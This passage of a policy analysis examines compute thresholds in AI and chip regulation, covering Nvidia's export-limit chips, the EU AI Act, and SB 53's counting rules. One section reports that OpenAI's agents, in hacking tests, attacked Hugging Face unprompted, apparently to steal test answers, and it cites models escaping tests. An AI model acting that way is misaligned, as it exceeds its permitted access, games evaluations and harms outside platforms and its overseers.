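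On 8 December 2025 the president went further and decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, along with a full-speed link and faster memory. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a critical forum post, attributes the decision to lobbying by Nvidia and calls the H200 six times as powerful as the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

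The Bureau of Industry and Security published the details in January, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming a refusal. The rules now included a limit on memory speed, though a generous one. The seller must report the chip's link speed and memory capacity, but the rule sets no limit on either.

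Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200 at a TPP of 15,832 and the MI325X at 20,800, 1 percent below the new cutoff. AMD launched the MI325X in October 2024, more than a year before the cutoff existed, and officials wrote the rule with that chip in mind. Its position just below the cutoff is therefore not evidence of avoidance, as it could be if the cutoff had come first.

The Bureau's new policy also guards against tailored chips by covering only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. A seller must explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch. The total TPP of a chip's exports to China may not exceed half the total TPP of the same chip delivered to American customers. If Nvidia designed a version only for China, it would have no American sales, so Nvidia could not export any under the policy. An independent American laboratory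 must now test a sample from every shipment, whereas in 2022 and 2023 the Bureau used the highest figures in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

Few of these chips have reached China. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, after China issued its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each buyer must keep most of its US allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China.

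The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records of licences the Bureau granted between December 2025 and May 2026, marked "Approved, not shipped". *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that in November Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, and left Chinese data centres out of its forecast. With licences available, China's import policy now seems to hold back sales more than the American limits do.

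### Workaround or compliance

American officials came to see the A800 and H800 as a way for Nvidia to keep selling China what the rule was supposed to withhold. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that chips not covered by its first limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and that it was changing the test to prevent "technical workarounds".

Nvidia answered that the A800 met a clear government test. The Bureau had written and published that test and had tried not to interfere too much with ordinary trade, so it must have expected companies to sell chips below the limits. When a commenter suggested that companies' sophisticated compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, the Bureau replied that such programmes "follow the rules as they are written". That reply supports Nvidia's side, because a company cannot easily comply with a limit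 that officials did not think to set.

Nvidia's reading is legally correct. All these chips count as avoidance, because the company published their capabilities and sold them openly. Whether they also count as threshold gaming depends on whether the design changes reduced the risk, and the chips differ on that. The A800 and H800 are clear cases of gaming, because a slower link did little to stop a determined buyer from training a large model. The RTX 4090D is a milder case, in which Nvidia cut processing power by 11 percent and gained a complete exemption. The H20 is harder to place. The Bureau was mainly worried about training, and for that use Nvidia gave up most of the chip's power, which is roughly what the rule required. For running models, however, the H20 met the limit only on paper, and that use became more important once developers began building models that reason at length before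 they answer.

There was evasion as well as legal avoidance. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, inside an AI processor from Huawei, a company that American rules barred TSMC from supplying. TSMC had made the chip for another customer. Under rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2025, a manufacturer cannot rely on the customer's word alone. It must presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless a trusted designer vouches for the chip's performance or the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This addresses false statements about a chip, but the A800 was a problem even though every statement about it was true.

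### Heavier cars in Japan

The chip example involves a handful of products from one company. Japanese cars are the best comparison for an effect measured across a whole industry. Japan set fuel-economy targets in steps according to weight, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under an older schedule, a petrol car weighing 1,265 kilograms had to travel 16 kilometres per litre, but one weighing 1,266 kilograms had to travel only 13. A manufacturer whose 1,250-kilogram car travelled 14 kilometres per litre could comply either by redesigning the engine or by making the car 16 kilograms heavier.

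Koichiro Ito and James Sallee's *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) found that new cars sold in Japan between 2001 and 2013 bunched at the weights where the fuel-economy target became easier. When the government moved the steps, the clusters moved with them, so a liking for round numbers or particular sizes cannot explain the pattern. Ito and Sallee estimated that manufacturers had made about 10 percent of cars heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to whoever they hit, so the steps worked against the policy's purpose.

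Japan's fuel-economy rules used car weight much as the chip export rules used link speed, which Nvidia reduced for the A800. Regulators used both measures to sort products into groups, but neither was what they ultimately cared about, so manufacturers could change a product's weight or link speed to move it into a different group. The Japanese evidence is stronger in one respect, because Ito and Sallee could compare thousands of car versions under two sets of weight steps, while the evidence for chips is the designs themselves.

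### Why chips show it so plainly

Anyone can use a chip's specification sheet to calculate how close it comes to a limit. The H20, for example, scores 2,368 against a limit of 2,400. By contrast, outsiders can often only guess at a closed AI model's compute.

Chipmakers also have far more to lose than AI developers if they exceed a limit. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the licence requirement was introduced, many times any plausible cost of complying with the AI laws in California or Europe. This explains why Nvidia was willing to give up 85 percent of a chip's processing power, while an AI developer might cut a training run by 10 percent. Nvidia also had to make this reduction for only one market, and it continued to sell the full H100 everywhere else.

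Finally, a chip is easy to adjust. Engineers can disable some cores or slow down a link on an existing design, and they know the result before they sell any units. Developers can adjust a training run almost as precisely. The larger difference is that outsiders can compare the A800 with the A100, which shows what Nvidia would have sold without the rule, but they have no equivalent comparison for a training run that stops short of a threshold.

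## Which computing counts toward the total

To calculate a model's training compute, a developer first has to decide which computing to include. It may train the model in several stages, run experiments beforehand, generate training text with other models and reuse older weights. If a law doesn't count some of this work, a developer can get under the threshold by shifting computing to it, without necessarily making the model weaker.

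Under California's SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, and its preamble extends this to activities meant to improve the model before release, such as generating synthetic data. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines say that, with exceptions, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

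### One model, stage by stage

Suppose a developer uses 10^24 FLOP on experiments and 8 × 10^24 on its main training run. Some of the text for that run comes from a larger model that another firm trained. The developer then fine-tunes its model and uses 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning.

In the experiments, the developer trains small models to compare methods, then discards the models. The Commission does not count this work, because it improves the final model only through what the researchers learn. SB 53 does not mention experiments, and they are not part of the "original training run" in the ordinary sense of that phrase. But if the developer starts its main run from the weights of a promising experiment, the Commission counts the compute that produced those weights.

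Both laws count the main training run. The Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower the total. It excludes operations that a developer repeats only to save memory. California's definition covers both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU Act mentions only floating-point ones, which leaves some room to argue about whether training with integer arithmetic counts under the Act.

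Text written by a model is called synthetic data. Suppose the other firm's model has 400 billion parameters and writes a trillion tokens for the developer. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter:

2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data if the data is not publicly accessible. This includes compute for rejected text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The exemption does not depend on who published the data, so a developer could apparently lower its total by posting its own dataset online. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data. A regulator could treat generating it as part of the training run, but a developer could argue that it is preparation, like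 scanning books.

Both laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples and typically adds less than 1 percent to the compute of the main run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This can add much more compute. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its R1 model's compute for post-training.

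Much of the compute in reinforcement learning can go into generating the model's attempts rather than training on them. Training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one, so if the model generates ten answers for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 10 of every 13 operations. The share was even higher for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute.

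When the developer trains on the other firm's text, it is distilling that firm's model, known as the teacher. The Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher, and SB 53 does not mention distillation. If the teacher was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the developer's own total. Leaving out the teacher's compute still makes sense, because otherwise a tiny model trained on a few thousand chatbot answers would count as one of the most advanced in the world.

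The guidelines are less clear about a developer that distils its own large model into a small one. The exception for teacher models does not distinguish a developer's own models from anyone else's. But elsewhere the Commission lists distillation among the steps in developing a single model, and treats everything a provider does after the main run as part of that model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines give a distilled version the compute of the original. On that reading, a small copy of a model above 10^25 would also be above it.

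A developer can also reuse weights directly by continuing to train an old model, averaging the weights of several models, or using a small model's parameters to fill part of a larger one. The larger model then learns faster than it would from random starting values. In all these cases, the Commission counts the compute that went into the reused weights.

SB 53 is harder to apply when a developer builds on someone else's model. Suppose a start-up downloads an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. The definition of a frontier model includes the original run, so the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. But the Act's duties fall on frontier developers, and it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold in training the model. The start-up has used only 3 × 10^25,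 so it could argue that it has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

### What the total comes to

The table gives the example's total under several counting rules, rounded to two significant figures. The second row assumes that the model wrote ten answers for each one it trained on. Fine-tuning uses too little compute to change the rounded totals.

| What the developer counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
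|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 8.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run, and reinforcement learning without the attempts | 8.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Main run and all reinforcement learning (the stages SB 53 names) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus writing private synthetic data (the Commission's count) | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus discarded experiments | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The Commission's count, plus the teacher's own training | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

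All these totals are below California's 10^26 threshold, but a developer using ten times as much compute at every stage would face the same problem there.

In this example the model crosses the European threshold because of reinforcement learning. If the developer had used only 1.5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on whether the synthetic data were public. The total would be 9.5 × 10^24 if the data were public and 1.03 × 10^25 if they were private.

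Even when developers agree on what to count, estimating the total from the model's design may give a different result than estimating it from the chips' running time. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 sets of estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both results and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^24 and the other 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.01 × 10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold.

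The European Commission accepts either method, so this developer could report 8.5 × 10^24 if it honestly believed that was the better estimate. It would have to document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute in case later training took the model over 10^25.

### When another firm modifies the model

Under the guidelines, all the work that a provider does on its own model after the main run, or has others do on its behalf, adds to that model's total compute. Another firm that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission expects a change to be significant when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that will exempt most fine-tuning.

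If the original model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that is about 2.7 × 10^24. A second firm that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning on the model exceeds that third and becomes a provider. It must also count the compute used to train the weights it started from, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and triggers a presumption of systemic risk.

If the second firm uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead, the modified model's total is 1.05 × 10^25, still above the European threshold of 10^25. But the modification took only 31 percent as much compute as the original, so the firm does not become a provider under the one-third test. The original developer's model remains at 8 × 10^24, below the threshold, so it seems that neither firm has to notify the Commission. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

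An earlier draft would have covered this case by making the modifier a provider if the combined compute exceeded 10^25, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* says the proposal applied only if the modifier knew the total or could reasonably be expected to know it. The Commission dropped this proposal from the final guidelines. The Commission could still find that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly, since the one-third test is only indicative, and it can designate a model whatever its compute.

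The test also depends on how the modifier counts reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A firm that used 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning could argue that generating attempts contributes only indirectly. If the model made ten attempts for each one kept for training, about 0.7 × 10^24 would remain, which is 9 percent of the original model's training compute and well below a third.

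Setting the limit as a fraction of the original model's compute has a practical advantage. Training a larger model on the same amount of new text takes more compute, so a fixed limit would be stricter for firms that modify large models. But a fraction also allows very large modifications. A firm that starts with a model trained on 6 × 10^25 FLOP can add almost 2 × 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider, nearly twice the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model.

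If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission uses one of the legal thresholds instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 if the original has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it does not. For the 8 × 10^24 model, this lowers the limit about 80-fold, from 2.7 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, so a modifier has good reason to find out the real figure.

Several smaller modifications can add up to a large one. The table follows the same original model through three rounds of training, each using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

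| Round | This round as a share of the original | All rounds as a share of the original | Model's total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 1.05 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 31% | 63% | 1.30 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 31% | 94% | 1.55 × 10^25 |

If the original developer does this work, all of it counts and the model crosses 10^25 in the first round. If another firm does it, that firm becomes a provider in the second round if the Commission adds the rounds together, but never becomes one if the Commission counts each round separately. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify which method applies and advises firms to keep track of every modification.

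The problem is harder when three different firms each do one round of modification, because none of them alone exceeds the one-third limit. If each firm's limit is a third of the total compute behind the version it received, the limit also rises with each round. Three modifications just under the limit would take the total from 8 × 10^24 to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

It is also unclear who is responsible for a modification below the limit. Orrick infers that the original provider usually remains responsible for the model's compliance, although the Act does not require modifiers to inform the provider. Providers can require reports by contract, but restrictive licence terms could disqualify those releasing open models from the Act's open-source exemptions.

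### Four gaps in the earlier rules

Pistillo and Villalobos's *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examined the AI Act and President Biden's executive order before the Commission issued its guidelines and California passed SB 53. It identified four ways a developer could get a better model without a matching increase in counted compute: fine-tuning, reusing models through distillation and similar methods, expanding a small model, and using more compute when the model runs. The paper is a legal analysis supported by published technical results, and it gives no evidence that any developer used these methods to avoid a rule.

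The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting it once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, in one round or several combined. They wanted to catch developers who were really continuing the main training, without making regulators track every small adaptation. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

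They derived the 15 percent from the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. The loss in those experiments varied by about 1 percent, so they took a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. With an exponent of 0.15, the compute needed for that fall is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, an increase of 14.4 percent, which they rounded up. The calculation has a flaw, because the exponent describes only the reducible part of the loss. If half the loss were irreducible, a 2 percent fall in the whole would require a 4 percent fall in the reducible part, and about 31 percent more compute. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, well over half of a large model's loss is irreducible, so the real figure would be higher still.

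A small amount of fine-tuning can also improve a model more than the scaling law implies. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Erben and colleagues describe a similar result for Tülu 405B, an openly documented model. Training it to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in its original training, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A 15 percent rule would exclude the added compute in both cases, and including it would barely change the total.

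Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators address distillation and related methods either by covering any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or by lowering the threshold tenfold for models trained this way, to 10^24 in Europe. They based the second proposal on estimates that reusing models reduces the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. However, their own chart of distilled language models shows a reduction of 60 percent, or a factor of 2.5. Some of their other examples compare the sizes of the student and teacher rather than the compute needed to reach the same ability. A tenfold lower threshold would therefore be too strict for some student models.

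Their evidence on expanding small models is more direct and shows savings of 20 to 76 percent compared with training from scratch. They suggested a European threshold of 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings.

SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines later closed the fine-tuning gap for developers that train their own models by counting all fine-tuning compute, which is stricter than the 15 percent proposal. The Commission also counts the compute used to train an expanded model's older weights, and California's "other material modifications" probably covers it too. Neither rule adjusts the threshold for the compute that expansion saves.

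The rules still leave much of distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, unaddressed. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private data with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. SB 53 mentions neither. The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate provision for distilled models, but the later version dropped it. Neither SB 53 nor the guidelines count the compute used to run a finished model toward that model's total.

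### The cost of counting everything

To keep the count manageable for developers, Erben and colleagues would include computation by default if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself would count, because their value depended on how well the program was playing at the time. Computation used to generate a synthetic dataset that any developer could use would not count, although the researchers acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission followed the preamble and counts this computation when the data is private.

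They also disagree about models made by combining the weights of other models. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute used to train the largest one. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 10^25. The Commission's rule adds all ten, for a total of 10^26. The researchers reason that combining models does not add their abilities together, and that counting all the compute would discourage a useful technique. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with several slightly smaller ones, but had seen no evidence of this.

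To reduce paperwork, they would let developers leave out minor operations that together take less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They argue that estimates are about that uncertain anyway and that thresholds are meant to separate models whose compute differs tenfold. This is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10^25, but less so near the threshold. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 could leave out 19 percent and report 9.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The problem would matter less if the Commission also followed their advice to raise the threshold to 10^26, because most of the models near it would then come from developers that have several other models to report.

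A complete count can also require information that the developer does not have. A developer that buys text from another firm's closed model may not know how many parameters the model has, and it cannot measure the work done on that firm's chips. Its own chip records can be ambiguous too, because they show how much work the chips did but not what each operation was for. The developer would have to keep separate records for every stage, including for samples it later threw away.

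Checking the count is even harder. An inspector can compare the main run with the size of the developer's cluster, but cannot tell from the text in a training set which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer rejected. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute and protecting employees who report violations. The performance check could reveal undeclared training, but would also flag developers that had found a better method.

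Small modifiers are the least able to keep such records, but under the one-third test most of them don't have to. A firm that fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens uses about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. If the original took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that is less than a sixty-thousandth of the amount that would make the firm a provider, so a rough estimate is enough. If a law instead required every modifier to add up the compute of all earlier versions and their teacher models, the firm would have to reconstruct the history of a model it had downloaded for free.

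## Whether AI developers stay below the lines on purpose

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, yet under California's law a model below that line is not a frontier model. The disclosure gives little support to the suspicion that Anthropic kept models under the line on purpose, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to land just under a limit, but it is too brief to rule that out.

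According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes and that some of the models used well under 10^26. He gave no total for any single model and did not explain in detail how Anthropic counts compute. backslashN reports that he later confirmed the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, which had been the largest question about what he counted. It is still unclear whether the figure includes work such as generating private synthetic data, which the European Commission would count.

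A company deliberately staying under a line would have little reason to publish any of this. McCandlish made the disclosure while arguing for tighter rules, and accepted that it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a line at 10^25 for large developers, which he expects would cover more Claude models. The request may partly serve Anthropic's own interests. If its largest models are above 10^26, it already has most of California's duties, and a lower line would mainly burden rivals that have none. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, warned that a 10^25 line could raise smaller developers' costs and help richer laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Still, if Anthropic had trimmed its training runs to get under 10^26, the lower line it wants in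 California would remove the benefit of doing so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack, the agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. KQED notes that OpenAI had not told them to break into another company's servers. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents took part, essentially to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing.

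An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He may be right, because developers have to report critical safety incidents only for models above that line. The state merely encourages reports about smaller models, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. But McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so he presumably had no direct knowledge of how much compute OpenAI's models took.

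OpenAI might have had no duty to report the attack even if it had trained the models with 10^27 operations. The research organisation LawAI points out that three of the four kinds of incident in the law require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, except in evaluations designed to bring out that behaviour. LawAI considers it far from clear whether the attack qualified. New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way, so a lower compute threshold alone might not have led to a report in any of the three states.

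Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor was wrong to veto his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would have had the same gap if the threshold was the problem. OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

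The state government has also concluded that developers should report more. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It presents a report, written with outside experts, that recommends wider incident reporting. Wider reporting could close the gap whether the compute line or the definition of an incident caused it. None of this suggests that OpenAI chose its models' compute with California's law in mind.

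### More ability from the same number of operations

According to an Epoch AI article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, pre-training, the main training run, took up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when European legislators drafted the AI Act. The article argues that the total number of training operations has since become a worse guide to a model's ability, mainly because reinforcement learning can improve a model much more per operation than further pre-training.

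The article's main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company probably built from GPT-4o. The added training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on the hardest level of a mathematics test. According to the scaling laws described earlier, a tenth more pre-training compute would have cut GPT-4o's reducible loss by only 1.5 to 1.7 percent, and Epoch AI thinks the scores would barely have changed.

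Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then spends a tenth as much on reinforcement learning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the European threshold. A regulator who sees only total compute would see a 10 percent increase, but the model may have improved as much as GPT-4o did.

The comparison overstates what training alone did, because o1 also spends more time reasoning before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its model R1-Zero before and after reinforcement learning. The model solved 10 percent of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at the start and 71 percent after 8,000 training steps. Those steps used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers, so some of its gain depends on using more compute when it answers.

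Reinforcement learning may not keep using so little compute. When Epoch AI wrote, developers were increasing the compute they used for reasoning training about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reinforcement learning that starts at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. European and Californian rules both count reinforcement learning, so using as much compute for it as for pre-training doubles the total. Heavier use of the method would push some models back over the thresholds.

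Distillation can also lower a model's compute count, and developers have a strong commercial reason to use it because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability and took 3 percent as much compute to train. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need only 3 × 10^24 and would fall below both the European and the American lines. That ratio is probably too low for current models, since the distilled language models that Pistillo and Villalobos charted used only about 60 percent less compute. Either way, a company that distils a model purely to reduce its running costs may find that it has no duties for the smaller version.

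Some efficiency gains have nothing to do with regulation. OpenAI spent about $43,000 in 2019 to train GPT-2, an early language model. Willison (2026) quotes figures from nanochat, an open project that now slightly beats GPT-2's score in three hours for about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Cheaper and faster chips explain part of that drop, so the number of operations has fallen by less. No frontier law has ever applied to a model as small as GPT-2, so the people who improved the method had no threshold to avoid.

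### Computing after training

A developer can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or try a problem many times and choose the best attempt. It may also use tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI notes that, with no additional training, OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them.

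No compute threshold now in force counts inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to produce answers, toward the model's total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's voluntary frontier code, and found that none attaches a duty to inference compute. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts and reasons for longer. The hundredfold ratio is an illustration, not a measurement, and the real ratio must depend on the task. Repeated attempts help most when good answers are easy to recognise, as with a computer program that can be tested.

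The amounts involved are tiny beside a training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14. Suppose that a user instead lets it write 100,000 tokens of reasoning and make 100 attempts:

2 × 10^11 × 10^5 × 100 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is 10,000 times as much as the short answer but only one fifty-millionth of California's threshold, so adding one user's task to the training total would barely change it. Fifty million such tasks would use as much compute as a training run at the threshold, but the developer could not know before training whether users would run that many.

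A developer could stay below a training compute threshold by training a weaker model and having it reason for longer, but this is expensive for a popular product. The developer saves on compliance once, then pays for the extra reasoning every time a customer asks a question. The method makes more sense for a model that only the developer's own researchers use, or for a criminal who needs the model to succeed only a few times.

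### What avoidance would look like

If developers were limiting compute to avoid the laws, the pattern in their training totals should differ from what efficiency alone would produce.

| Evidence | If developers avoid the lines | If they only want efficiency | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training totals | Many just below 10^25 or 10^26, few just above | No clustering at either line | Some Claude models are well below 10^26, but most developers keep their totals secret |
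| Timing | Totals change when a law is proposed or takes effect | Compute for a given ability falls steadily, whatever the law | Anthropic had a leading model well below 10^26 before SB 53 became law |
| Disclosure | Companies near a line reveal less | Secrecy follows competition | Secrecy began before the thresholds, and Anthropic has now revealed more |

The model in the second row is Claude Sonnet 3.7. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, a writer reports that Anthropic contacted him and said that Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Under the earlier assumptions for a laboratory's training run ($2 per chip-hour, with chips at 40 percent of a peak of 10^15 operations a second), 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25.

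Anthropic probably trained Sonnet 3.7 at least partly while President Biden's executive order, with its 10^26 reporting line, was in force. But at a fifth of that line, the model was much too far below it for avoidance to be a good explanation. It was also probably above the European line of 10^25, which Anthropic evidently did not try to stay under.

What happened next is the best support for the suspicion that Anthropic stayed below the line on purpose. Anthropic said in 2025 that its future models would be much bigger. If its typical model had grown fivefold a year from 2 × 10^25, it would have reached 10^26 in early 2026, just as California's law took effect, and exceeded it for the rest of the year. Instead, most of its models that year stayed below 10^26. An outsider who knew only these facts might well conclude that Anthropic had deliberately stopped at the line.

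There are simpler explanations than deliberate avoidance. A company can limit growth to a few very large models and keep the others cheap enough to sell widely, which would fit McCandlish's "most". It can also use additional chips for research and for serving customers. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, before any American state had a frontier law in force, so training runs can stop growing for a while without a legal cause. And if one of Anthropic's models is already above 10^26, the company gains little by keeping the others below.

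A developer's silence about training compute is weak evidence that it stayed below a threshold on purpose. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's training compute in March 2023, before any of these thresholds existed, and AI labs generally keep such figures from competitors. A company whose model used 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26, would have a second reason for secrecy, but outsiders could not tell the difference. Anthropic's statement is slightly more informative because the company disclosed something that both reasons would favor withholding, but without totals for individual models, outsiders can't tell how close each one came to the line.

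### Why counting models has not settled it

A bunching test needs an accurate count of the models near each line, and the best public data come from Epoch AI. Its *Tracking large scale AI models* shows the number of models above 10^23 FLOP rising from 11 in 2020 to 81 by 2024. Almost half of the 81 have downloadable weights, and most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP to train. Outsiders can usually estimate the training compute of these open models fairly well, but near the legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a larger share of models are closed and the estimates are rougher.

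There are also few models near the lines. Epoch AI had counted 33 at or above 10^25 by June 2025. A tenfold range contains about 24 steps of 10 percent each, so even if all 33 had been between 10^25 and 10^26, there would have been only about 1.4 models per step. Only a handful of models were above 10^26 in mid-2026. If a single developer stopped just short of either line on purpose, its model would look the same as one that landed there by chance.

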